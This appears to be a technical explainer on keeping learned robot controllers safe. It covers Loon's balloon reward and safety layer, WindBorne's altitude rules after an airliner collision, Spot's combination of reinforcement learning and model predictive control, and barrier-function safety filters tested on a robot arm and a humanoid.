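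*High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-part reward for Loon's main controller. The controller earned reward for each step within 50 km. Outside that radius it earned a smaller amount that fell exponentially with distance, so that a near miss scored higher than a distant one. The third part encouraged safe use of power through a penalty rather than a hard constraint.

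### The rules around the network

Candido says that a "safety assurance layer" surrounded the network, but does not list its rules or say whether it ran on the balloon or on the ground. The network ran in a data centre. The simulator has the same kind of layer, which its documentation says is meant to prevent the balloon from running out of power, flying too low, or having too high or too low a *superpressure*, the amount by which the pressure inside the balloon exceeds the pressure outside. Once the envelope is fully stretched, extra gas or heat raises the pressure instead of the volume. If the pressure falls too far, the envelope may collapse.

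Pasetsky and colleagues give the simulator's altitude range as 15.4 to 19.1 km. They also report that the safety layer disables downward pumping when the battery charge falls below 2.5% and does not allow it again until the charge is above 5%. As with the Neural Simplex rover, the gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. But here the layer removes one of the network's three options instead of handing control to a second controller, so the balloon can still rise or stay where it is. The documentation contains no pressure thresholds and no explanation of how the layer corrects a balloon that is too low.

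### One decision at night

Suppose it is 4 a.m., two hours before the solar panels start to produce power, and the battery is at 12%. The balloon is about to drift out of range, but a wind lower down would carry it back. The communications equipment uses 4% of the battery an hour, and the pump uses another 6% an hour while it runs. (These figures are invented, but the thresholds are the simulator's.)

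1. The network compares its three actions. It estimates that sinking will bring the highest return, even after the penalty for using power, and requests it.
2. The safety layer checks the request. The height and pressure are normal and the charge is above 2.5%, so the layer allows it.
3. The pump runs for half an hour. The balloon reaches the better wind with 7% of its charge left, and the network stops pumping.
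4. The equipment continues to drain the battery, which falls below 2.5% at about 5:37. The layer now disables the pump. The balloon reaches sunrise with 1% of its charge and can sink again once the battery has recovered to 5%.

Now suppose the network keeps pumping. The layer stops the pump at 4:57, when the charge reaches 2.5%. The equipment uses up the remaining charge in about 38 minutes, and the balloon loses power about 25 minutes before sunrise, even though the layer has followed its rule exactly.

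A rule that kept this balloon in its safe set would have to take account of the time, much as the cart's braking rule takes account of speed:

charge ≥ 4% × hours until sunrise.

At 4 a.m. the balloon must keep 8% in reserve, which leaves 4%, enough to run the pump for 40 minutes. A fixed threshold of 2.5% is enough only in the last 38 minutes of the night. Before then, the balloon depends on the network having learned to save power or on someone switching equipment off.

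According to the simulator's documentation, the layer protects only partially against each failure, and critical failures can still occur in extreme conditions. Pasetsky and colleagues tested a planner that samples many random sequences of actions, and in 92 of 1,000 simulated flights the pressure became too high and the flight ended early. Loon's network lost no balloons on the same flights, so its training evidently provided some of the protection. The planner's losses aren't apparent from the average share of time in range, which was 30.1% for the planner and 29.6% for the network, even though lost balloons counted as out of range for the rest of their flights.

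### The flights of 2019 and 2020

Loon first flew a learned controller over Peru in July 2019. A second balloon nearby used StationSeeker, the controller Loon's engineers had refined by hand over many years. Both flew without human intervention, and the learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. The result was encouraging, but it came from a single pair of balloons flying in similar weather.

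The larger test lasted 39 days over the Pacific and used a newer network called Perciatelli44. It steered a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours, equivalent to about three balloons flying continuously. Loon chose a place near the equator where StationSeeker was known to do very well, but Candido reports that the network kept its balloons within 50 km of the target more often than StationSeeker did and used "far less power". He gives no figure for either.

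The saving came from flying differently. StationSeeker steered towards the centre of the area, and the wind often carried the balloon out of the other side, so it had to turn back. Perciatelli44 approached more slowly and let the balloon drift near the edge. This left more power for the communications equipment, which was the purpose of the flight, and for larger manoeuvres when a balloon left the area. Candido does not say how often the safety layer intervened.

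Alphabet closed Loon in 2021, and Google released the simulator the next year with both controllers included. According to the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *About RL HAB*, Aerostar has also used deep reinforcement learning to suggest heights for its balloons.

### A planner that beat the learned controller

Loon had compared its network with a hand-built controller. Pasetsky and colleagues compared the network with model predictive control, which many researchers had considered impractical for balloons because the winds are uncertain. Their planner simulates the next 12 hours, repeatedly adjusts the planned actions to reduce a penalty score, carries out the first 72 minutes of the plan and then plans again.

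Over 10,000 simulated two-day flights, the planner kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Perciatelli44, a difference of about 1.8 hours a day. The planner also broke the power limit less often, averaging 8.7 violations per flight to Perciatelli44's 22.1. Perciatelli44 therefore ran into its battery rule regularly, even though its reward included a power term.

The planner also penalises low charge, which probably helps to explain its better record. It minimises the square of the distance from the station in kilometres, plus a battery term that rises steeply as the charge falls through 10%. The battery term equals the penalty for being 4 km from the station at 15% charge, 35 km at 10%, and nearly 50 km at 5%. The planner therefore has a strong incentive to save power well before the hard limit at 2.5%. Its simulations also include the loss of the pump below that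 limit, so its plans can account for the rule.

The planner respected the power limit better than Perciatelli44 and also earned more of the reward that Perciatelli44 had been trained to maximise, by 513 to 426, although respecting the limit might be expected to reduce reward. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that either the network could not represent a good enough long-term strategy or its training stopped too soon. Either way, some of Perciatelli44's violations seem to have come from poor optimisation, since they did not lead to a higher score.

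The comparison was limited to simulation, and the planner used the simulator's own model of the balloon, so only the winds could differ from its predictions. The planner still beat Perciatelli44 when it used cruder models, though Perciatelli44 did better when the researchers raised the errors in the wind forecast above about three times the usual level. Google has reported a retrained version of Perciatelli44 that stays in range about 38% of the time, which would close most of the gap, but Pasetsky and colleagues could find no public release to test. The planner needs about 120 times as much computation per step as Perciatelli44, but that takes only 0.13 seconds, which hardly matters when decisions are minutes apart.

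### An altitude limit added after a collision

The simulator's altitude range starts at about 50,500 feet, well above where airliners cruise. WindBorne, a company that flies long-lasting weather balloons, had balloons that lingered much lower. On 16 October 2025, something struck the first officer's windshield on a United Airlines Boeing 737 flying at 36,000 feet over Utah and showered both pilots with glass. The captain had minor cuts and the other 111 people aboard were unhurt, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents. The cabin kept its pressure, and the aircraft diverted to Salt Lake City.

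WindBorne had lost contact with a balloon in the area at about that time, and has since acknowledged that the airliner hit it. The balloon had spent the previous hour between 35,800 and 36,200 feet. The captain noticed an object on the horizon, but the impact came before he could mention it. The NTSB's figures for the aircraft's speed and the wind imply that the airliner and balloon were closing at about 470 knots, so the crew could hardly have been expected to avoid the collision.

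WindBorne says in *Our Balloons* that it complies with US and international rules, which classify balloons like these largely by the weight and density of what they carry. The payload weighs about 2.7 pounds. A light payload reduces the damage from a collision but not the chance of one. WindBorne describes its flight system as "AI-powered" without saying whether the navigation is learned, but the balloons would need an altitude limit either way.

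Four days after the accident, WindBorne deployed software to minimise the time its balloons spent between 30,000 and 40,000 feet, with automatic checks across the fleet, according to its *Hardware and Software Changes* (2025). The company also began to reshape the ballast to spread the force of any impact. An early version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the balloons no longer hovered in that band, which roughly halved the fleet's time there. WindBorne later extended the band to 46,000 feet.

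The new rule forbids balloons from lingering in the band but lets them pass through, because they have to cross those altitudes to reach the stratosphere. This lowers the risk of a collision but doesn't eliminate it, and doubling the fleet could cancel the benefit of halving each balloon's time in the band. For the crossings, WindBorne also added software that compares each balloon's path with the live positions that aircraft broadcast and changes the balloon's altitude to keep them apart. The company was testing this software at first but now says it is in operation.

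According to WindBorne's 2025 account, the balloons receive new flight plans by satellite, so this kind of avoidance depends on a working link. If a balloon loses contact for too long, it automatically ends its flight. A balloon in the stratosphere would then descend through airliners' altitudes without new instructions from the ground.

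## Spot: a learned policy above a model-based walking controller

The balloon simulations compared a planner and a learned policy as alternatives. Spot, a four-legged robot from the US company Boston Dynamics, uses the two together. A learned policy helps to decide how the robot should step, and a planner beneath it turns that decision into movement, using a model of the robot's body and the ground. Customers use Spot to inspect factories, nuclear plants and mines, where floors can be wet, greasy or cluttered. Falling is the main failure that its walking software has to prevent.

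### How a planner keeps a robot on its feet

The planner uses model predictive control, like the balloon planner that beat Loon's network. On a walking robot, each planning cycle typically has four steps:

1. The controller estimates the robot's *state*, which includes the position, tilt and speed of its body and the angles of its joints.
2. A model of the robot's mechanics predicts how the state would change if the feet pushed on the ground in a given way. The period that the prediction covers is the *horizon*.
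3. An optimiser searches for the pushes with the lowest *cost* among those that satisfy the constraints.
4. The robot carries out the first moment of the plan, and the cycle starts again from a new measurement.

A simple cost adds up, over every moment of the horizon,

w₁ × (error in speed)² + w₂ × (tilt)² + w₃ × (effort)²,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term matters. The cost resembles a reward with its sign reversed, but the planner minimises it afresh in every cycle and learns nothing from the result.

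The constraints describe what the body and the ground allow. Each joint has a range of angles and a maximum torque, and a foot in the air cannot push on anything. A foot on the ground slips if it pushes sideways too hard, so the planner requires

sideways force ≤ μ × downward force,

where μ is the coefficient of friction between foot and floor. Spot weighs 33.8 kg, or about 332 newtons. When it trots on two feet at a time, each foot carries about 166 newtons. If μ is 0.6, each can push sideways with up to 100 newtons, and the robot can brake at no more than 5.9 metres per second squared. On a greasy floor where μ is 0.2, those limits fall to 33 newtons and 2 metres per second squared.

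These constraints are hard within the plan because the optimiser rejects any plan that breaks one, however well it scores on the objective. Friction and joint limits are standard in planners for legged robots, but Boston Dynamics has not listed the constraints Spot's planner uses.

### Dozens of plans and a score

Step timing is harder to optimise than the forces. At any moment, each of the four feet is either on or off the ground, which gives 16 combinations, and over ten moments there are more than a trillion possible sequences. Planning is far easier if something else chooses the sequence first.

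Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how Spot's earlier production controller chose its steps. In less than a millisecond, the controller evaluated dozens of predicted horizons, each with a different series of steps suited to the robot's state and the terrain. It scored each of these plans, and the robot followed the one with the highest score. Robots using this controller averaged hundreds of hours between falls.

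Running many planners in parallel used computing time and energy on a robot whose battery lasts about 90 minutes. The scoring system was also hard to change safely. At one customer's site, Spot has to step over the rim of a container for catching spilled liquid, onto a floor that may be slippery. Engineers could adjust the scores to favour higher, more careful steps there, but the same change might make the robot worse on stairs.

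### A policy in place of the scoring

Release 4.0 of Spot's software combined reinforcement learning with model predictive control to address both problems. According to Boston Dynamics, the existing model-based controller still handles the part of walking it did well, and the learned policy handles the part of the strategy that engineers found hard to program. The robot no longer needs to run several planners at once, so the policy evidently replaces much of the earlier comparison of dozens of plans.

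*RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with a similar arrangement, in which a trained agent sends gait and navigation commands to a model predictive controller. The agent learns by trial and error when each foot should touch the ground, so the controller doesn't have to search through all the possible contact sequences. Spot's policy may use different commands.

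The reward for Spot's policy had terms for following navigation commands, for not falling and for not bumping the body into its surroundings. Training therefore only penalised falls, and Boston Dynamics does not say how heavily. The company says that training produces a policy that works better "on average" across the simulated conditions, so the policy could still get worse in a few of them.

### What the planner restricts, and how the robot can still fall

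Spot's planner computes forces for every step, whereas a safety filter alters a command only when the command would break a limit. If the policy makes a bad choice, the planner still searches for forces that satisfy its constraints. The step may be clumsy, but the planner will not choose forces that require more grip than its model estimates the floor can provide.

The model's value for the floor's friction coefficient, μ, may be wrong. Suppose the model uses 0.6, but grease has reduced the true value to 0.2. To brake, the planner assigns each of two feet 60 newtons of sideways force, well below the 100 that would be available if μ were 0.6. The floor can supply only 33, so the feet slide even though the plan satisfied every constraint. The robot then has to recover with quick steps, and it will sometimes fail.

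A planner with a short horizon can also miss a fall or crash that is already unavoidable. The cart in the first section, moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, needs 0.5 metres to stop even if its brakes work instantly. With a horizon of 0.3 seconds, its planner predicts only the first 0.42 metres of that braking. If the wall is 0.45 metres away, the plan breaks no constraint, but the cart still hits the wall a moment later. Engineers can prevent this by requiring every plan, like a simulated rescue manoeuvre, to end in a state the robot can maintain.

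After a hard shove, there may be no plan that satisfies all the constraints. Many planners then replace hard constraints with penalties that allow some violation, because a robot that is tipping over still needs a command. Boston Dynamics does not describe how Spot handles this case.

GretAi's *Boston Dynamics Releases Updated Spot Variant for Research Purposes* (2024), a repost of a news article, says Spot fell once every 50 km on average at about the time of release 4.0. Boston Dynamics said then that its robots together walked nearly the circumference of the Earth every three months, which would mean roughly 800 falls in that time. At top speed Spot covers 50 km in under nine hours, so the "hundreds of hours" between falls must include a lot of standing still, or come from different robots. The company reports that the new policy made falls less likely, even on very slippery ground, but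 gives no figure for the improvement.

The planner also prevents some useful movements. Boston Dynamics says that the hybrid "largely imposes the limitations of the modeling on the full control system". One limitation is the assumption that steps follow a regular, repeating pattern. When its engineers combined a learned policy with a different model-based controller without that assumption, Spot climbed boxes more than 70 cm high, which is taller than its normal walking height of 61 cm. So a robot can keep a model-based layer and avoid many of the restrictions if engineers choose a better model.

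### How an update reaches customers

Boston Dynamics trains the policy on its own computers and sends the finished version to customers in a software update, whereas some experimental quadrotors learn in flight. The process has several stages:

1. *Training.* The policy practises in over a million simulations, with random stair sizes, ground roughness and friction.
2. *Regression tests.* Engineers run the new policy through simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty, for instance by lowering the friction until the robot can no longer cross. They check that it does better in the scenarios they wanted to improve and no worse in hundreds of others that the current software already handles well.
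3. *The internal fleet.* The policy then runs on the company's own robots, which walk day and night, indoors and outdoors, on stairs and in simulated weather, for over 2,000 hours a week in total.
4. *Retraining.* When a robot falls or gets stuck, engineers try to reproduce the event in simulation, and add it to the training or test scenarios if they succeed.
5. *Release.* Customers receive the policy after thousands of hours of simulated and real running.

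This is a form of conservative adaptation, since the controller changes only after tests have supported the change. Two thousand hours a week equals about 12 robots running without a break, and that much running helps separate an improvement from luck. If the old controller fell once every 300 hours, the fleet would record about seven falls a week. A new policy that halved the rate would record three or four, but the old controller would also record three or fewer in about one week in ten. Over four weeks the expected totals are 27 and 13, and the old controller would record 13 or fewer less than 1% of the time.

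Rare failures are much harder to find. One that happens every 100,000 hours would appear about once a year in the internal fleet, so customers might well encounter it first. Boston Dynamics says that retraining protects against failures it has "already seen", and some falls can't be reproduced in a simulator. Testing on real robots partly makes up for the guarantees the planner lacks, but it only estimates how often Spot falls and doesn't prove that it won't.

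### Running at 5.2 metres per second

In 2024 Boston Dynamics also began to offer researchers a version of Spot that lets their software control the joints directly, so a learned policy can move the legs without going through the planner. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), buyers have to accept that this may make the robot behave in unexpected ways "not consistent with its documentation".

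In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this access to train what they describe as the first *end-to-end* policy on the robot, meaning that one neural network controls all of its walking. Most of the team works at the Robotics and AI Institute in Massachusetts. On a rubber running track, their Spot sustained 5.2 metres per second (about 19 km/h), more than three times the standard controller's top speed of 1.6 metres per second, with all four feet leaving the ground between steps.

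Fifty times a second, the network receives the body's speed, rotation and tilt, the commanded speed, the angles and speeds of the joints, and its own previous output. It then outputs one number, a, for each of the 12 joints. A simple rule converts each number into a torque in newton-metres:

torque = 60 × (0.2a + default angle − current angle) − 1.5 × joint speed.

The rule acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards a target angle, with a damper to stop it from swinging. If a joint is at rest at its default angle, an output of 1 results in a torque command of 12 newton-metres. The rule does not account for friction or balance, so the network has to learn about both in training.

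Miller and colleagues rewarded the policy for matching the commanded speed and penalised it for slipping feet, hard landings, jerky actions and large torques. A simulated run ended when the body or any part of a leg above the foot touched the ground. The simulator also limited torques to what the real motors could produce. The planner in Spot's hybrid controller can reject forces that would make a foot slip, but in this work a slip only reduces the policy's reward. The robot still kept its footing on plastic sheets covered with soapy water, and once stayed up after a knee hit the ground. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to balance without a planner, though a few demonstrations are not enough to estimate how often the robot would fall over months of work.

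### Where the extra speed came from

The planner's constraints explain only part of the gap between 1.6 and 5.2 metres per second. Miller and colleagues' first end-to-end policy had direct access to the motors but reached only 3.8 metres per second. The researchers then ran it on the real robot, recorded how the joints moved, and searched for the settings of eight simulated friction and motor limits that best reproduced the recordings. A policy trained with the new settings, and with only minor changes to the reward, reached 5.2, so the last 1.4 metres per second came from a more accurate simulator.

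The other 2.2 metres per second are harder to explain. The 1.6 metres per second comes from a product specification, and Miller and colleagues did not test the standard controller on their track. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* calls this speed a "max nominal speed" for normal operating conditions, so the controller may be able to go faster than the company allows.

There are good reasons for the product's speed limit. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, Spot needs at least 0.22 metres to brake from 1.6 metres per second, and at least 2.3 metres from 5.2. Its depth cameras see only about 2 metres ahead, so at the higher speed it could not reliably stop for an obstacle that came into view. It would also hit a person with more than ten times the energy, about 460 joules instead of 43. The same reasons would apply equally to an end-to-end policy in a factory.

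The two controllers also have different jobs. The running policy does not use the cameras and was trained on only slightly uneven ground, while the standard controller has to manage stairs, obstacles and clutter. Some of the gap probably comes from the planner, because assuming regular steps rules out some fast movements, just as it ruled out climbing the tall boxes. Measuring that part would require raising the standard controller's speed limit, running both controllers over the same ground, and comparing their falls as well as their speeds.

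### Learned and model-based control since 2025

Boston Dynamics has continued to combine the two approaches. In a job advertisement for a *Reinforcement Learning & Controls Research Scientist* on the Spot team, the company asks for learned policies that "integrate tightly with Spot's control stack". The advertisement does not specify whether that stack still includes the planner from release 4.0.

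Boston Dynamics uses model predictive control differently with its humanoid, Atlas. In August 2025 the company described a policy that controls the whole robot 30 times a second, using camera images, the robot's measurements of its own body and written instructions. People had produced the training examples by operating Atlas remotely through a model predictive controller. The policy therefore learned from movements the controller had shaped, but copying them does not by itself enforce the controller's constraints. Atlas has also learned some skills through reinforcement learning. Boston Dynamics engineers explained in Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot* (2026) that Atlas learned to lift a refrigerator by practising on a huge number of simulated variations, with different weights, positions and amounts of grip.

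In November 2026 Boston Dynamics showed an experimental Atlas with wheels for feet, which it does not plan to sell, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026). The robot combines conventional model-based motor control with a learned policy for the whole body. A report quoted in Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026) says the combination is more agile than either method alone, but supports this with a video rather than measurements. Andy Wu, the engineer who trained the policy, next wants to find out how it responds when a motor fails. A failed motor would also make the conventional controller's model of the robot wrong, so that controller might be no more reliable than the policy.

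## A robot arm and a humanoid: correcting a learned controller's commands in real time

A safety filter interferes far less with a learned policy than a planner like Spot's does, so engineers can add one to a finished policy without retraining it. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tests such a filter on the Kinova Gen3, an arm with seven joints, and the Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19. The filter uses a method called *control barrier functions*; the standard introduction is *Control Barrier Functions* (2019).

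### From a safe set to a limit on each command

Let h be a number that measures how far the robot is from leaving its safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside, so the robot is safe for as long as h stays at or above zero. A rule that acted only at the edge would have to stop the robot instantly. The barrier method instead limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

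where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge h is large and may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks along with h, and at the edge h may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀ and always falls as fast as the rule allows, it equals h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

Take a robot that moves along a line towards a wall at x = 1 metre, and suppose its command u is simply its velocity. Then h = 1 − x, and h falls at the rate u, so the rule becomes

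u ≤ α(1 − x).

With α = 2 per second and the robot at x = 0.8, the velocity may be at most 0.4 metres per second. The filter reduces a command of 1 to 0.4, but doesn't change a command of 0.3 or a command to back away. If the policy steadily commanded 1, the filter would start reducing the command at x = 0.5, or at x = 0.9 with α = 10. A larger α therefore leaves the policy more freedom, but the filter then slows the robot more sharply.

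A real command contains one number for each joint, and many different commands may satisfy the rule. The filter finds the one nearest to the policy's by solving this problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − policy's command‖², subject to rate of change of h ≥ −αh for every limit.

This is a *quadratic program*, in which the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares and the constraints are linear in u. Computers solve small ones in well under a millisecond. With a single limit, the solution removes just enough of the motion towards the edge to satisfy it. If the robot at x = 0.8 can also move sideways, and the policy commands 1 towards the wall and 0.5 along it, the filter reduces the first to 0.4 and leaves the second at 0.5.

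The rule assumes continuous correction, while a computer holds each command until the next update. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves that the rule carries over to discrete steps, with an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. But if the robot at x = 0.8 held its permitted command of 0.4 for a step as long as 0.6 seconds, it would travel 0.24 metres and hit the wall.

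### Why a torque-driven joint needs a condition on acceleration

The robot in this example can change its velocity instantly, but a motor's torque sets the joint's acceleration, so the velocity takes time to change. Because the rate of change of h depends on velocity, the rule above does not directly limit the torque.

Engineers get round this by applying the rule twice. Let g be the rate of change of h plus αh, which the first rule requires to be at least zero. If g in turn may fall no faster than −αg, the two rules combine into

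acceleration of h + 2α × (rate of change of h) + α²h ≥ 0.

*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) uses this form with α = 2. For the robot and the wall, with speed v, it gives

acceleration ≤ 4(1 − x) − 4v.

At x = 0.5 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the robot has to brake at 2 metres per second squared or more. The braking eases as the robot slows, and the gap to the wall shrinks smoothly towards zero.

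Suppose the filter first takes over at x = 0.8, with the robot moving at 1 metre per second. The formula sets the braking at 3.2, but the robot hits the wall a third of a second later because the braking it sets decreases too quickly as the robot slows. Steady braking at slightly more than 2.5 would have stopped it in time. The guarantee covers only states in which g is at least zero, which here means v ≤ 2(1 − x), a limit that depends on speed, like the cart's in the first section.

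Some arms have low-level motor controllers that follow velocity commands closely. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) notes that a filter on velocity is enough for these arms, provided the tracking error decays exponentially and the designer shrinks the safe set to allow for that error.

### What the filter limited on the two robots

Muraccioli and colleagues' filter enforced four kinds of limit. It applied the acceleration condition just described to joint angles and to the distances between parts of the robot's own body. Torque affects speed directly, so joint speeds needed only the simpler rule, acceleration ≤ λ × (speed limit − speed), where λ plays the role of α. Motor torques had fixed upper and lower bounds. None of the limits concerned people, obstacles or falling over.

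At each step, the filter solves for the joint accelerations and then converts them into torques using a model of the robot's masses. A *disturbance observer* estimates the effect of outside forces or model errors from the difference between the robot's measured motion and the model's prediction. The filter includes that estimate in its calculation.

The researchers compared two ways of keeping the corrected command close to the original, minimising either the change in torque or the change in the resulting acceleration. Suppose, ignoring the coupling between joints, that 1 newton-metre accelerates a light ankle by 100 radians per second squared and a heavy hip by only 1. A change of 1 newton-metre then counts equally at either joint under the torque method, but a hundred times more at the ankle under the acceleration method, which therefore favours altering the hip. When no limit is close,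 both methods leave the policy's command unchanged.

The arm used a publicly available policy for reaching towards targets, trained without any safety constraints. The policy ran 100 times a second and the filter ran 1,000 times a second. In normal use, the arm moved back and forth ten times between two targets 200 millimetres apart, and statistical tests ruled out the filter adding more than half a millimetre to the arm's ordinary variation. The researchers then replaced the starting posture used in training with the manufacturer's default. Without the filter, the policy drove a joint past its limit and the arm's built-in protection shut it down. With either version of the filter, the arm stayed within its limits and kept running.

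### The humanoid: from 10.04 violations per second to 0.80

The H1 walked with a policy trained by a method called Constraints as Terminations, in which breaking a limit may end the training run at random, so that the policy loses the reward it would have earned later. Training covered joint angles, torques and collisions between the ankles. The filter kept those limits and added joint speeds and collisions between other parts of the body. The policy ran 40 times a second and the filter 400 times, taking about 0.35 of the 2.5 milliseconds available. The robot ran for about a minute in each condition, with these results:

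| Violations per second on the real H1 | Policy alone | Filter, torque measure | Filter, acceleration measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

On the real robot, the policy broke torque limits about nine times a second despite being trained to respect them, which shows that training may do little to enforce a limit on hardware. In simulation, it broke torque limits 3.14 times a second and no other limits, and both versions of the filter eliminated all violations.

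The fall from 10.04 to 0.80 is a 92% reduction, but nearly all of it comes from torque, and simply clamping the torque would probably have achieved most of that. For joint speed, where the barrier condition matters, the filter reduced violations by about a quarter with one measure and increased them by about a quarter with the other. A one-minute run would have roughly 63 violations without the filter and 48 or 79 with it, so the differences may be partly due to chance. The fact that the arm avoided a shutdown is better evidence that the barrier conditions work on hardware.

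The two measures of closeness also gave different results on the real robot. With the torque measure, the filter changed the policy's torques by 2.6 newton-metres on average, compared with 12.4 with the acceleration measure. The acceleration measure preserved accelerations 14% better in simulation, but only 1% better on hardware. To predict accelerations, the filter has to divide by the robot's modelled masses, and Muraccioli and colleagues had found that the official model of the H1 was wrong by more than 8 kg, an error they corrected only approximately. The torque measure is therefore the safer choice when the model may be inaccurate.

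### Why some violations remain

The filter limits the acceleration that its model predicts, and the real acceleration differs by whatever the disturbance observer has missed. As an invented example, suppose the observer misses a force that accelerates a joint by an extra 4 radians per second squared, and λ is 20 per second. Once the joint exceeds its speed limit by 0.2 radians per second, the filter requires 20 × 0.2 = 4 radians per second squared of braking, which cancels the extra acceleration. The joint may therefore stay up to 0.2 radians per second above its limit for as long as the error lasts. In general, an error of δ in acceleration can lead to an excess speed of up to δ/λ. Muraccioli and colleagues prove this bound, which guarantees that any violation will be small but doesn't rule violations out.

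On a walking robot, the largest errors probably come when a foot strikes the ground. The force jumps within milliseconds, but the observer smooths its estimate to suppress noise, so it reacts late. The H1 also has no force sensors in its feet, so the researchers had to infer contact from its knee torques. They think the observer's delay contributes to the remaining speed violations. The estimate was almost exact in simulation, which would explain why no speed violations occurred there.

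### Fewer violations, but as many falls

The researchers ran 200 simulated trials of each controller from matching starting points to test whether the filter made the robot walk worse. Each trial ended after 60 seconds, or earlier if the robot fell or broke a limit by a set amount, such as 1 degree of joint angle. To provoke violations, they commanded a high speed on flat ground and used a policy trained with reduced margins between the ankles.

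The policy alone lasted 2.59 seconds in the median trial, and every trial ended in a violation (84% joint limits, 16% collisions). Clamping the torque made no difference. With the filter, the median rose to 3.10 seconds for the torque measure and 2.96 for the acceleration measure, and every trial ended in a fall instead. This is a gain for a robot whose hardware shuts down when it breaks a limit. But when the researchers counted only falls, the unfiltered policy lasted about as long as the filtered ones, so the filter protected the joints but had little effect on balance.

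The rough-ground trials used a different policy, the one used on the real H1, and the median trial lasted 10 to 11 seconds with every controller. Falls ended 42 to 53% of the filtered trials. Very few trials reached 60 seconds, so the filtered robot must still have broken a limit in about half of its trials. One reason is that the quadratic program sometimes had no solution.

### No permitted command

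Two limits can contradict each other. The robot approaching the wall at x = 0.5 has to brake at 2 metres per second squared, and if its brakes manage only 1.5, no command satisfies both the barrier condition and the limit on braking. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that the filter then returns no command. The designer therefore needs a further fallback. On rough ground, the H1's limits conflicted in about 5% of cases with the torque measure and 11% with the acceleration measure. The researchers tried damping the joints and, separately, temporarily reverting to the policy with clamped torques, and found no significant difference in how long the robot lasted. Reverting to the policy switches off most of the safety limits while they conflict.

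A common remedy is to let the filter break the barrier condition by an amount s, called the *slack*, and to add a large penalty ws² to the quantity it minimises. The program then always has a solution, but a penalty has replaced the hard constraint. In the example with u as the velocity, α = 2 and a policy that always commands 1, a weight of w = 100 raises the permitted command at x = 0.8 from 0.4 to 0.406. The robot is still moving at 0.01 metres per second when it reaches the wall, and it comes to rest 5 millimetres past it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that some slack generally remains at any finite weight.

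Here the designer can move the barrier 5 millimetres forward. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) use the same remedy for robots that cross each other's paths in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*. They prove an upper limit on the slack and enlarge the safety margin to cover it. Increasing the penalty cannot remove the part of the slack that comes from the robots' limited braking.

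It is better to rule out the conflict in advance. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for finding the region in which a machine with linear dynamics always has a permitted command. Yun and colleagues build their barrier from the simulated rescue manoeuvre described in the first section. As long as that manoeuvre works from the current state, its first command satisfies every constraint and stays within the motors' limits, so the program has at least one solution. Their proof assumes an exact model of the robot, and they tested the method only in simulation, on machines with up to ten state variables, whereas a walking humanoid has several times as many.

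### Standstills and cycles

A filter can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose the goal is directly behind a round pillar and the policy always steers straight for the goal. The filter removes the part of each command that points into the obstacle. When the robot reaches the pillar, that part is the entire command, so the robot stands still.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that these unwanted resting points lie only on the edge of the safe set, where the filter's correction exactly cancels the motion the main controller would produce. Changing α or choosing another h for the same safe set does not remove them. The paper also shows that a filtered robot can circle forever or move away without limit, even when the unfiltered controller would have brought it to its goal from any starting point.

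A resting point matters more if it is stable. If the controller pulls equally strongly in all directions, a robot slightly to one side of the line slides round the pillar, and only a perfectly aligned robot gets stuck. But if the controller corrects sideways errors much more strongly than forward ones, it pulls the robot back to the line, and robots starting anywhere in a region around it get stuck at the same point. For a pillar with a radius of 1 metre whose centre is 2 metres from the goal, this happens when the sideways correction is more than three times as strong as the forward one.

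Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, therefore tune the controller and the filter together. Their algorithm simulates the filtered robot from many starting points and adjusts the controller's strength in each direction, α, and the weights that define the nearest command. In a course with five oval obstacles, the original design had three stable resting points and one unstable one. After tuning, only unstable points remained, and the robot reached its goal from every start they sampled. Some unstable points must remain because the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and with a smoothly varying controller, there must be a starting point between those that lead to one side and those that lead to the other from which the robot takes neither route. Noise will usually dislodge a real robot from an unstable point.

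These experiments used a simulated point moving in a plane under a very simple controller. A neural network can't be tuned in quite this way, although retraining it with the filter active has a similar purpose. Robots that share a space may also deadlock, each waiting for another to move. Rostomyan and colleagues derive conditions on yielding that rule this out.

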